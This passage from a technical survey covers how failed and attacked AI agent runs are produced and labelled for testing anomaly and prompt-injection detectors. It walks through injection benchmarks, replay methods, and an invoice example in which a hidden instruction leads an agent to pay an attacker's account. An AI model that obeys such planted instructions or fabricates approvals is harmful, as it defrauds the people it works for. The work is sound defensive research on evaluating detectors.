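*VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that removes or replaces one step of a recorded failed run and replays the rest, to test whether the failure depends on that step. The task-failure edits in TrajBench are meant to make the task fail, but finding out how many do would require running them in a similar way. Until someone does, the "task-failure" label is misleading if read to mean that the task actually failed.

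A language model writes the steps after the edit by predicting how an agent would react. It also has to make up the tool results, because no environment exists to supply them. When the invoice agent submits a payment of €42,000, for example, the model invents the bank's reply. A real payment tool might reject the call because the manager approved only €4,200, but a model instructed to stay consistent with the error may well write a confirmation.

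Those instructions also mean that the simulated agent never recovers, although real agents often do. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,403 naturally occurring errors from 1,259 traces of agents operating websites and desktop applications. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every annotation. The agents resolved 725 of the errors (52%) without outside help, often within a few steps. In 172 of those cases, the trace showed no distinct point where the agent recognised its mistake. The recovery rate was 55% in the computer-use tasks and 33% in the web tasks, but the annotators may have missed some recoveries in the web traces because these lacked screenshots.

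This makes edited traces easier to judge than real ones. In TrajBench, errors are supposed to persist to the end, and the normal traces passed a filter for coherent reasoning, so any sign of an error is nearly enough to call a run anomalous. In deployment, a detector that relies on such signs would also flag runs in which the agent corrected its own mistake. A test on TrajBench can't show how many such alerts to expect.

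### Running the changed step

Alternatively, the tester can execute the change through counterfactual replay: return to a point in a run, substitute a different action, and let the agent continue with real tools to see whether the outcome changes. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this method to turn failed runs into successes and successful runs into failures, and so labeled more than 2,000 failed runs from six multi-agent systems.

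For a run that had failed, a language model with access to the correct answer proposed a small correction to the first step, and the system simulated the rest of the run again. If the run still failed, the model moved on to the second step, and so on. The first step whose correction led to success was labeled the decisive error. For a run that had succeeded, the system corrupted a randomly chosen step and ran the rest. If the run then failed, the corrupted step became the label; otherwise, the system tried another step.

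The search through a failed run is biased because an agent may succeed on a second attempt for reasons unrelated to the correction. *ReplayRCA* measures how often this happens with placebo runs, which repeat the original action. When *ReplayRCA* restarted failed runs from a random step without changing anything, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded, even though the collection contained only tasks that the agent usually failed. Suppose the true error in the invoice run is at step 6, and each replay of the five earlier steps has a 10% chance of succeeding anyway. If these chances are independent, the search stops too early with a probability of 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Replaying each step several times, with a placebo for comparison, reduces the problem but multiplies the number of runs. *Causal Agent Replay* has the agent choose the step again and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts,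 so it also doesn't rely on a single change from failure to success.

Even with enough repetitions, the earliest step whose correction saves the run may not be the onset. In one failed 44-step run from *ReplayRCA*, an agent pays refunds for late deliveries and then sends the customer an inadequate email. Replacing the email at step 43 made all five continuations succeed, compared with one of five for the original email. But replacing step 34 with a lookup of a particular order also helped, with three successes compared with none. AgenTracer's rule would therefore put the label at step 34 or earlier. The agent's original action at step 34 may have been reasonable, and the lookup may only have supplied information that it needed later. An engineer can use this kind of label to find where an intervention would have worked, but determining when a detector should first have raised an alarm requires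 a different label.

Testers who use replay may also discard the runs in which the agent recovers. AgenTracer keeps a corrupted run only if it fails. Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed runs, includes only injected errors that turned a success into a failure, according to *ReCast* (2026). Xu and Gao (2026) explain in *Auditing Failure Attribution* that an extra instruction in the agent's prompt causes an error at one step, and the run then resumes. The later steps are therefore the agent's own, unlike those in TrajBench, but the selection still removes every case of recovery, which a test of anomaly detectors also needs.

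### What a replay has to restore

A replay is informative only if the agent really continues from the state it was in. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, proposed a reporting standard for this. Anyone who claims that an agent failed because of something in its history should restore the state at that point, change only the part of the history that the claim names, and let the same agent continue. They distinguish four kinds of change:

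- repairing errors in the history;
- attributing the same text to a different source, such as a tool instead of the user;
- substituting harmless content of the same length;
- inserting an error where there was none.

To cause failures, a tester would use the last of these. The harmless content can serve as a control, since a long history alone may also make an agent do worse.

Many labels don't meet this standard. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite AgentLocate as an example. It defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would change the outcome, but has a language model estimate which step that is from the log. They would also accept an estimate validated against executed cases.

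The standard further requires a replay certificate, which is a measured rate at which restored runs agree with the original when nothing has been changed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested the need for one with a scripted agent, to exclude variation from a language model. They made the agent's tools fail at random, saved 24 states, and restored each five times. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had omitted the position of the random number generator, and saving it removed every difference. The final grade was the same in all cases, so comparing only outcomes would not have revealed the problem.

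In a second environment, they found that copying back the database files had no effect until they also reset the copy the program held in memory. The program gave no error message. None of the replay methods they reviewed reports a measured certificate.

Exact agreement may be impossible when the agent uses a model on someone else's server. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to one such model. They could compare four pairs of responses, and none matched. When exact agreement is impossible, the tester has to rely on repeated continuations with a placebo.

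### One payment under both methods

Take step 6 of a normal invoice run, the payment of €4,200 to account 4417, and change the amount to €42,000.

With perturb-and-complete, the generator receives steps 1 to 5 and the altered payment. It writes a confirmation from the bank, a ledger entry for €42,000 and a report that the invoice is paid. The label is a task failure at step 6. The tester needs only the old trace and a language model, so the method is practical for a company that has kept its logs but has no safe copy of its payment system.

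With replay, the tester restores a test copy of the payment system, the ledger and the agent's context to the moment before step 6, submits the payment of €42,000, and lets the agent continue. Suppose the tester does this ten times. In six runs, the tool rejects the payment because it exceeds the approved sum, and the agent corrects the amount. In one run, the payment goes through, but the agent notices the discrepancy while writing the ledger entry and has the payment reversed. In the other three, the agent notices nothing, and the supplier receives €37,800 too much. AgenTracer's rule would keep only those three. A test of anomaly detectors could use all ten, marking step 6 as the onset and recording the outcome separately. It could also include ten continuations with the correct amount as a control.

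The tester can also start from a real run in which the agent paid €42,000, and change the amount to €4,200 to see whether the rest of the run goes well. The tester has to restore the state from before the payment. If the tester restores the state from after the payment and corrects only the history that the agent reads, the agent sees a payment of €4,200 while €42,000 is missing from the company's account. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn against this combination because no real run could have produced it.

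## Attack datasets and how attacked runs are labelled

Testers can use public datasets to get attacked runs. Some supply simulated environments with tasks and attacks, and the tester runs an agent in them to get traces. Others supply finished traces with a verdict on each.

### Environments that produce attacked runs

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions. This gives 1,054 cases, each in a plain version and a more forcefully worded one. Every request leads to a tool call whose result includes text an outsider could have written, such as a product review or a shared note. The attacker's instruction goes in that text. The test begins once the agent receives this result. The attack succeeds if the agent then calls the tool the attacker wanted and, in cases of data theft, also sends the data to the attacker. The traces are very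 short. Every one contains an attack, so a tester has to find normal runs elsewhere.

In *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the agent carries out whole tasks in a simulated office, chat service, travel agency or bank. The dataset has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and pairing them within each environment gives 629 attack cases. The hostile text sits in placeholders inside emails, files and other data that the tools return. After the run, one program checks whether the agent completed the user's task, and another checks whether it met the attacker's goal, for example by transferring money. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't use a language model as the judge because a successful injection might hijack the judge too. Every user task also runs without an attack, so the dataset can supply both normal and attacked runs.

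*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) covers more points of entry. The hostile text can arrive in the user's prompt, a tool result, the agent's long-term memory or the system prompt, which contains the agent's standing instructions. The benchmark has ten agents with 50 ordinary tasks, plus 400 attack tools. An attack succeeds if the agent uses the attack tool. The same tasks are also run without an attack. The attacker adds the attack tool to the agent's list of tools, so a tester should add it in the clean runs too. Otherwise a detector could recognise attacked runs from the list alone.

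A run can go wrong without an attack. With no attack present, the agents in Agent Security Bench completed an average of only 29% of their tasks across 13 language models, and one model completed none. If a tester labels all of these runs as normal, a detector that correctly flags the agent's own mistakes will appear to raise false alarms.

*Agent-SafetyBench* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) has 2,000 cases in 349 simulated environments, with 250 cases for each of eight kinds of risk, such as leaked data or lost property. Most cases involving tools contain no explicit jailbreak (a prompt designed to override a model's safety training). In one case, a user asks for the current infection rate, and the agent passes on a wrong figure without calling the tool that would have checked it.

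A language model trained on 4,000 hand-labelled runs labels each new run as safe or unsafe. It labelled 91.5% of a 200-run sample correctly, compared with 75.5% for GPT-4o. A perfect detector would therefore score only about 91.5% against these labels, and a detector that made the same mistakes as the labelling model could score higher.

### Collections of finished runs

*R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024) contains 569 short records, averaging 2.6 turns, that people labelled as safe or unsafe. Prompt injections from InjecAgent account for 414 of them. The other 155 involve no attacker. In one, a user who is leaving home asks an agent to turn off the electrical devices, and it turns off the security cameras too. Of the 569 records, 52.7% are unsafe. For the safe ones, Yuan and colleagues chose situations in which the agent could have caused harm but didn't, so a false-positive rate measured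 on them is weak evidence of the rate on ordinary traffic.

*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) has 1,000 runs, 503 safe and 497 unsafe, averaging nine turns. Language models wrote the runs, including the tool results. The hostile text can enter through the user's request, a tool result or a tool's description, and in some runs it takes effect only several turns later. The generator uses the same scenario to build an unsafe run, in which the agent gives in to the risk, and a safe run, in which the risk is absent or the agent handles it properly. Reviewers checked every verdict and changed five. Each unsafe run also has labels for the source of the risk, the agent's failure and the resulting harm, but not for the step where the run went wrong.

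GPT-5.4 had the highest F1 on ATBench, at 0.767. Its precision of 0.685 and recall of 0.871 imply that it flagged about 40% of the safe runs. A program that flags every run would get an F1 of 0.66, and 10 of the 17 models tested scored below that. R-Judge is much easier than ATBench. GPT-5.2 correctly classified 90.8% of the records in R-Judge but only 69.0% of the runs in ATBench.

| Dataset | Size | Where hostile text enters | Who or what decides the label | Normal runs from the same source |
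|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 569 records | Tool results | People | Safe records, most of them with an attack |
| InjecAgent | 1,054 cases in two versions | One field of a tool result | A check for the attacker's tool calls | None |
| AgentDojo | 97 tasks, 629 attack cases | Data that tools return | A program that inspects the environment | The same tasks without an attack |
| Agent Security Bench | 50 tasks, 400 attack tools | User prompt, tool results, memory, system prompt | A check for the attack tool | The same tasks without an attack |
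| Agent-SafetyBench | 2,000 cases | Often no attacker | A trained language model | Runs that the model judges safe |
| ATBench | 1,000 runs | User requests, tool results, tool descriptions | The generator, corrected by people | Safe runs from the same scenarios |

All of these except ATBench date from 2024, and fixed security datasets age quickly. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of intrusion-detection datasets from the early 1990s, which were obsolete within two years but remained in wide use for over a decade. The paper also warns that developers may train models on a benchmark's data or format.

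At least four of the five older datasets were still in use in 2026. AgentDojo has grown to over 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). It was the main test in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), which covered 13 language models, and *StepGuard* (2026) used it to test a guard model that checks the agent's actions before the tools execute them. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) used all 2,000 cases of Agent-SafetyBench, and Li and colleagues used R-Judge as an outside test for a model they had trained on synthetic runs. The re-evaluation of detectors described below reuses InjecAgent's attacks. ATBench already has versions for two more agent systems, introduced in *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026).

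The datasets also overlap. R-Judge takes most of its records from InjecAgent, and Agent-SafetyBench adapts cases from R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. If a detector is trained on one dataset and tested on another, the same attack may therefore appear in both. Li and colleagues describe R-Judge as a collection of real agent records, but GPT-4 helped write the tool results in the InjecAgent cases.

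### Attack present, attack followed, harm done

A run can be labelled positive because an attack was present, because the agent followed it, or because harm resulted. These correspond to the fault, the anomaly and the task failure, and here too the earlier ones can occur without the later ones.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 invoice runs contain the hidden instruction to pay account 7750. The agent obeys in 40 of them. The bank stops 20 of those payments because the account is new, so the company loses money in the other 20.

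A text detector searches the invoice for instructions and flags 90% of the attacked runs, whether or not the agent obeys. A payment detector compares the account in the supplier's record with the account the agent pays. It flags 38 of the 40 runs in which the agent obeys, including 19 of the 20 with a loss, and none of the runs in which the agent ignores the instruction. Each detector also flags nine of the 900 unattacked runs.

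| What counts as positive | Positive runs | Text detector: recall | Text detector: false-positive rate | Payment detector: recall | Payment detector: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attack was present | 100 | 0.90 | 1.0% | 0.38 | 1.0% |
| The agent followed it | 40 | 0.90 | 6.6% | 0.95 | 0.9% |
| Harm resulted | 20 | 0.90 | 8.3% | 0.95 | 2.9% |

The payment detector's recall rises from 0.38 to 0.95 with no change in the detector or the runs. The text detector looks better than the payment detector under the first label and worse under the other two. Both rankings are valid, because a company needs the first label if it wants to know who is attacking it and the second if it wants to stop bad payments. The third label depends partly on the bank, which neither detector can observe, so it's a poor standard for judging a detector that reads only the trace.

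Results on R-Judge show the same effect with a real model. Among records with injections, GPT-4o flagged 91.5% of the unsafe ones, but also 58% of the safe ones, in which the agent did no harm. Among records without an attacker, it flagged only 11% of the safe ones. The model probably reacted to the hostile text itself. Many of the false alarms on records with injections would be correct if the label were "an attack was present".

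The datasets differ in what they count as a successful attack. InjecAgent counts a data theft only if the agent both retrieves the private data and sends it out. An agent based on Claude 2 retrieved the data in 26.5% of the valid cases but completed the theft in 14.8%, so nearly half of the runs in which it began to obey count as failed attacks. AgentDojo uses a program to check whether the attacker's goal was met, and reports that weak models often fail to carry out the attacker's task even when the injection has worked. If a tester uses the program's result as the label, a detector that correctly flags such a run is given a false positive.

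R-Judge officially labels records by outcome, but for some unsafe records it describes only a potential loss, which is closer to a label for behaviour. ATBench labels the source of the risk and the harm separately, but only for unsafe runs, so a tester can't tell from the labels whether the agent in a safe run resisted an attack or never encountered one.

AgentDojo makes all three fairly easy to record. The tester can check whether the hostile text reached the agent in a tool result, look in the trace to see whether the agent began to act on it, and use the program's verdict as a stand-in for harm.

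### A re-evaluation of prompt-injection detectors

Many prompt-injection detectors are small classifiers that screen each tool result before the agent reads it. Developers usually report these detectors' accuracy on public benchmarks. Liu (October 2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested whether such scores predict how a detector performs on the tool results an agent would actually receive.

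This required tool results with reliable labels. For each user task, AgentDojo stores a sequence of tool calls that solves it. Liu ran these calls without a language model, in an environment with no attack planted in the data, and recorded 339 results. All of them are therefore normal.

Liu then put hostile text into the placeholders, ran the same calls again and compared each result with its clean counterpart. Liu labelled the result as injected if the two differed and as normal if they matched, a method Liu calls differential replay. With the invoice agent, a tester would look up the supplier and read the invoice twice, once with the clean invoice and once with the altered one, and only the invoice text would differ. The method needs tools that return the same answer to the same call, since a changed timestamp would also count as a difference.

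Liu had first tried searching each result for the hostile text. But AgentDojo changes the line breaks when it formats a result, so the search missed every result with one of the attack templates and labelled those results as normal. Detectors that correctly flagged them would have appeared to raise false alarms.

The main AgentDojo set has 585 normal and 432 injected results. Liu built a second set by placing InjecAgent's attacks in product names in τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. This set has 1,533 normal and 584 injected results. The third set has 1,200 normal and 2,435 injected texts from BIPIA, an older benchmark of injections in emails, tables and answers to coding questions.

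Liu scored fifteen released detectors and two general language models used as judges. The judges received the user's request as well as the tool result. The table gives recall for some of these systems at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
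| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Judge, Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |
| Judge, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |

PIGuard ranked first of fifteen detectors on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. Liu compared the full rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of detector pairs that two rankings place in the same order minus the share they place in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The BIPIA and AgentDojo rankings agreed on 53 of the 105 pairs and disagreed on 52, so tau was 0.01. It was 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench and 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench, and neither value was statistically significant.

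At default thresholds, the detectors' ranking by false-positive rate was more consistent between the two agent benchmarks (tau = 0.67), and the rates on normal tool results ranged from zero to over 90%. False-positive rates on ordinary text poorly predicted those on tool results. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails but 30.1% of AgentDojo's normal tool results, and such false alarms can stop an agent's task.

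PIGuard also shows how a good-looking AUROC can mislead. Its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.83, but at its default threshold it flagged 20% of the normal results while catching 73.1% of the injected ones. When Liu raised the threshold to bring false alarms down to 1%, it caught almost none of the injected results.

The exact figures for AgentDojo are uncertain. The 585 normal results appear to be 195 distinct results, each counted once for each of three attack templates. A 1% false-positive rate therefore allows only one distinct false alarm, so a single unusual result can move the threshold a long way. The 95% interval for the Llama judge runs from 26.6% to 75.2%, so ten-point differences between detectors mean little. PIGuard's interval reaches only 4.4%, however, so the small sample does not explain its collapse.

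### What the detectors had trained on

Two detectors had public training data that Liu could search. PIGuard's contained 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, including the surrounding emails, tables and code. These inputs contained none of the attacks in Liu's main BIPIA test, because BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half. But both halves come from the same generator and go into the same kinds of document, so the test inputs still looked much like the training inputs.

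PIGuard's training data also included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but as short prompts instead of as parts of tool results. Liu placed all 62 in product names in τ-bench. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool results containing one of the 53 attacks from its training data and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine. Training on an attack's wording evidently didn't help when the surrounding text was different from the training examples.

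By contrast, Liu found no attack text from BIPIA, AgentDojo or InjecAgent in the five parts of Horizon-Labs's training data that contain injections in documents or tool results. Yet the detector led both agent benchmarks after training on structured tool results with planted instructions. Liu concludes that the form of the training inputs matters more than whether the detector has seen the same attacks.

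The comparison within PIGuard is the best evidence for this because the detector and the form of the test inputs stay the same. However, only nine of the attacks were new to PIGuard. The contrast between PIGuard and Horizon-Labs is weaker evidence because the two also differ in model and size. The search found only exact copies, so it could have missed paraphrased attacks in either training set.

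### How far the detection rates reach

Liu's test used no agent, so the labels record only whether an attack was present. A detector gets the same credit for flagging an injection that every agent would ignore as for flagging one that most would obey. The replayed calls also follow a correct sequence for each task, so the normal results probably include fewer error messages and dead ends than a real agent would produce.

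The average also depends on the mix of attacks. The Qwen judge caught 69% of the injections in one of BIPIA's five groups of attack goals and 1% in another. Liu used only one judge prompt, which asked about unrequested actions, so a different prompt might change these rates.

All the attacks were fixed texts from published benchmarks. An attacker who adapted to a detector would lower its detection rate, so Liu treats the measured rates as upper bounds. The false-positive rates depend on the format of the tool results but not on the attacker. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's results, PIGuard's false-positive rate at its default threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while its recall barely changed.

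## Datasets of natural failures and the trouble with their labels

A natural failure is one that nobody planted. To collect such failures, a tester runs agents on ordinary tasks, stores the traces, and has someone read them to find out what went wrong. A fault injector records each fault and its step when injecting it, but natural failures have to be labelled afterwards by judgement, which causes most of the problems with these datasets.

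### Where the runs come from

Most of the runs come from public benchmarks, where a known answer or a test program shows whether the agent succeeded. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a dataset built from questions in GAIA and AssistantBench, two collections of tasks for general-purpose assistants. Its 184 runs, all failures, come from 127 multi-agent systems. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) annotates all 2,790 runs of three language models on 465 research tasks in two agent frameworks. Its test set, TELBench, consists of 1,000 of these runs. *OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses runs of six models on tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether a model uses software tools correctly.

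Trajel, the dataset in *Beyond Final Answers*, covers 42 questions about industrial equipment, including the one about the chiller with the invented anomaly. Pathak and colleagues ran a stock-market assistant and a research-writing assistant, and varied the request, the language model and the agents' instructions. Some instructions were deliberately ambiguous, which made failures more likely without planting any particular one.

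*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) covers failures that need no attacker, but 536 of its 596 runs are synthetic rather than natural. A language model wrote safe runs, then altered some of them at one to three points. The other 60 runs reconstruct cases from audits of office agents.

| Dataset | Source of runs | Size | Normal runs | What has a label | Who or what labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
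| Who&When | GAIA, AssistantBench | 184 | None | One agent and one step per run | Three experts |
| Pathak and colleagues, stock market | Requests to an assistant | 4,275 or 4,725 | 38% | Run | A script, using paths that people wrote |
| Pathak and colleagues, research writing | Requests to an assistant | 894 | 36% | Run | A script, using paths that people wrote |
| HINTBench | Mostly synthetic | 596 | 28% | Run and risky steps | The generator, checked by three people |
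| Trajel | Industrial maintenance questions | 225 | 32% | Run, location and type of error | A language model and one person per run |
| OpenClawBench | Tool-use tasks | 31,264 | About 90% | Run, type and first harmful step | A language model, with people checking 440 runs |
| TELBench | Research tasks | 1,000 | None (32% of the 2,790 runs) | Every span | Language models propose, experts decide |

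Pathak and colleagues state that the stock-market dataset has 4,275 runs, but their normal and anomalous runs add up to 4,725. The larger number is probably right, since it equals 525 requests times three kinds of instruction times three models.

TRAIL and MAST are also often used for comparison. TRAIL has 148 runs on GAIA questions and programming tasks. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) describes TRAIL's labels as errors marked on individual spans. MAST has more than 1,600 runs from seven multi-agent frameworks and sorts failures into 14 types. Its labels apply to whole runs, as In, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, so they can't show whether a detector found the right step.

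Who&When, TRAIL and TELBench all draw on GAIA, so if a detector is trained on one and tested on another, the same questions may appear in both the training and test data. Datasets of natural failures also go out of date. The automatically generated teams in Who&When all used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and the mistakes typical of that model may be rare in the agents of late 2026.

### The decisive error and what it costs to find

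Who&When labels each failed run with one decisive error. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistaken action at step t, replace it with a correct one, leave the earlier steps alone and adjust the later ones. Call the new run τ⁽ᵗ⁾. The mistake is decisive if the original run failed and the new one succeeds. Where several mistakes qualify, the earliest one gets the label:

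t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }

The definition doesn't specify how much the later steps may change. If every later mistake is corrected too, repairing the first mistake always saves the run, so the first mistake counts as the decisive error even if it was harmless. If the agent instead continues on its own after the repair, it may make another mistake and fail anyway. The annotators didn't execute the corrected runs, so they had to imagine what would follow. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) uses the same definition and tells its annotators that they need not carry out the correction.

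Other datasets put the label elsewhere. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) labels the first mistake. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) present TraceElephant, which labels the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If an agent is supposed to catch a mistake and misses it, TraceElephant labels the missed check.

Suppose the invoice agent misreads €4,200 as €42,000 at step 3. At step 5, a checking agent, which has replaced the manager, should compare the request with the invoice but approves the request. The first mistake is at step 3, but the rule in TraceElephant points to step 5. A detector that raises its alarm at step 3 is therefore correct only if the label marks the first mistake.

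Finding these steps takes experts a long time. The three annotators of Who&When spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, which together average about 27 minutes per run. They had to follow each agent's reasoning and sometimes visit the websites it had used, to check whether the agent had overlooked the information or the site didn't have it. In the first round, each expert labelled a third of the runs and marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain. The group then discussed the uncertain cases until everyone agreed, and each expert reviewed another's work.

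For TELBench, seven experts each spent more than 300 hours on the 2,790 runs, or at least 45 minutes of expert time per run. Longer runs would take much more time. In MP-Bench, In and colleagues' dataset, an expert needed 31 minutes to judge all the steps in a run by a hand-built system, and these runs averaged 33 steps. At that pace, one expert would need about four hours for a run of 257 steps, roughly the median length of the programming runs in *LongRCA Bench* (2026).

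### How far annotators agree

If two people independently label the same runs, their rate of agreement shows how well defined the labels are. The raw rate can mislead when most runs are normal, because two people who rarely flag anything will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha also correct for chance and can handle more than two annotators.

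| Dataset | Labels compared | Decision | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceElephant | Experts, first round | Responsible agent or component | α = 0.72 |
| TraceElephant | Experts, first round | Failing step | α = 0.64 |
| OpenClawBench, 300 runs | Two people | Anomalous or normal | 92.7%, κ = 0.62 |
| OpenClawBench, 140 runs chosen by type | Two people | Anomalous or normal | 84.3% |
| HINTBench | Three people | Keep or reject a candidate run | 80.8%, κ = 0.54 |
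| Pathak and colleagues, stock market | Two people, through a script | Anomalous or normal | κ = 0.98 |
| Pathak and colleagues, research writing | Two people, through a script | Anomalous or normal | κ = 0.81 |
| Trajel | A language model and one person | Any unsupported claim or action | 78.6%, κ = 0.46 |

The first sample from OpenClawBench shows why correcting for chance agreement matters. Two people agreed on 278 of 300 runs (93%), but they would have agreed on about 81% by chance. After they settled the 22 disagreements, only 25 runs counted as anomalous. There were nearly as many disputed runs as anomalies, so different rulings could change a detector's measured recall considerably.

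The kappa values for the stock-market runs are very high because each annotator wrote down only the expected path for each request. A script compared the traces with that path and applied the fixed rules on repeated calls and errors, so the two annotators could disagree only about the path. Their kappa shows that they applied the rule consistently, but it doesn't measure whether a repeated call really is an anomaly.

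The agreement figure for Trajel compares a language model with a human reviewer, although *Beyond Final Answers* calls it inter-annotator agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.66 for agents acting outside their role to 0.18 for references to things that never appeared in the run. The paper attributes the low values to real ambiguity, but only one person reviewed each run, so the model may instead have been bad at finding those errors.

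Three annotators reviewed 1,147 candidates for HINTBench and agreed unanimously on 816. Wang and colleagues dropped the other 331. This makes the remaining labels more reliable but also removes the borderline runs on which a detector is most likely to fail. Detectors therefore probably score higher on HINTBench than they would if it included those runs.

### When several steps could be the cause

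Some of the disagreement may remain even among careful annotators, because a run can have more than one reasonable explanation. One example from In and colleagues is a task that an agent could approach by searching the web or writing code. An annotator who expects a search blames the step where the agent started to program, while one who accepts that approach blames a later step.

To measure how common this is, they hired three experts to independently label every step of 289 runs. The experts could mark any number of steps and also wrote down what the agent should have done instead. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, exactly two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%.

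These shares imply that when one expert marked a step, another marked the same step only about 48% of the time. If one expert's labels were scored against another's as the truth, precision and recall would both average about 0.48. A step-level detector with those scores could be doing as well as a qualified person.

In and colleagues treat the differences between experts as valid perspectives. They rank the steps by the share of experts who marked them and compare a detector's ranking with that one. But when only one expert marks a step, that may be a mistake. Having the same experts relabel some runs after a few weeks would help separate the two, because a real difference in perspective should persist, unlike a mistake.

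Labels also depend on the instructions annotators receive. For example, In and colleagues deliberately did not tell their experts what a correct run looks like. For an anomaly detector, a written policy can settle many of these judgments in advance. If the invoice policy requires approval for payments above €1,000, annotators don't need their own opinions on whether the agent should have waited.

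### What the log leaves out

Annotators can only judge what the log contains, and the logs in Who&When record what each agent wrote but not everything it had read. For the automatically generated teams, the logs include the agents' standing instructions and tools, but not the exact messages each agent could see when it made a decision. Chen and colleagues examined all 184 runs and concluded that in at least 21% of them, a developer couldn't reliably identify the cause of the failure from the outputs alone, so the labels for those runs are partly guesses.

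Suppose a log shows that the invoice agent paid account 7750 but leaves out the text of the invoice. The log would record the same payment whether the agent obeyed a hidden instruction, copied the account number from a forged invoice, or made the number up. In the first case the agent departed from its task, while in the second it may have done what it was supposed to do with bad information.

TraceElephant avoids this by storing the complete input of every language model call, together with the agents' configuration and tool results. It contains 220 failed runs from three systems, each with an environment for rerunning the agents. Missing inputs also make automatic methods less accurate. In one comparison, a model identified the right step in 30% of the runs with complete traces and in 17% with the outputs alone.

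To deal with this problem, Wang and colleagues kept a run in TELBench only if the trace itself contained enough evidence to verify the error. This gives clean labels, but recall on TELBench, as on AgentChaosBench, doesn't measure how well a detector finds errors that leave no evidence in the trace.

### A failed outcome is not a faulty process

The easiest label to collect is the task's outcome, because a program can check thousands of answers without anyone reading a trace. But some runs succeed despite a bad process, like the invoice run with the invented approval. Of the successful runs among the 2,790 research runs, 36.9% contained at least one error that affected how the agent reached its answer, such as treating an unsupported claim as established. This figure excludes errors that the agent later corrected.

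Liu and colleagues call this mismatch the outcome–process gap. Of their 31,264 runs, 31,135 passed the benchmark's check, and a language model labelled 2,904 of these (9.3%) as anomalous, for example because the agent ignored an error message or changed a file before resolving an ambiguity in the request. Two people read 300 runs from a later round of labelling and found 25 anomalies (8.3%), so the overall rate is plausible.

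Only 129 runs failed the check. If a tester used failure as the label, a detector that found all 2,904 anomalies would have a precision of at most 4%, even if it also caught all 129 failures. If people rejected almost half of the anomaly labels, the precision would still be below 10%.

Liu and colleagues also report that 92.7% of the successful runs with high-risk signals, such as writing to an outside file, were anomalous. This figure is less informative because the labelling model received the risk category along with the trace. The category was supposed to guide the model's attention, but it may have influenced the label.

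The reverse mismatch occurs when an agent does everything properly and still fails, for example because a website no longer has the information the task requires. Such a run is labeled anomalous based on its outcome, so a detector that correctly does not flag it loses recall.

Knowing the outcome of a run can also influence how annotators judge its process. TELBench's annotators saw the correct answer next to the trace, and those in *TRAJDEBUG* received the final outcome of each failed run. This information helps them find the cause of a failure, but someone who knows that a run failed may keep searching until some step looks wrong, and may judge the same step more leniently in a run that succeeded. One remedy would be to label a sample of runs without revealing their outcomes and compare these labels with those made by annotators who knew the outcomes.

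### Datasets without normal runs

Who&When, the TELBench test set and the 220 runs in TraceElephant include no normal runs. As in Advani's test on Who&When, such data can measure recall on whole runs, but not false alarms or AUROC. Precision on whole runs is always 1, because every flagged run is anomalous.

TELBench labels normal spans within its faulty runs, so it can be used to measure false alarms on individual steps. The false alarm rate may be different in clean runs, though, because a harmless search can look suspicious only because it follows a mistake.

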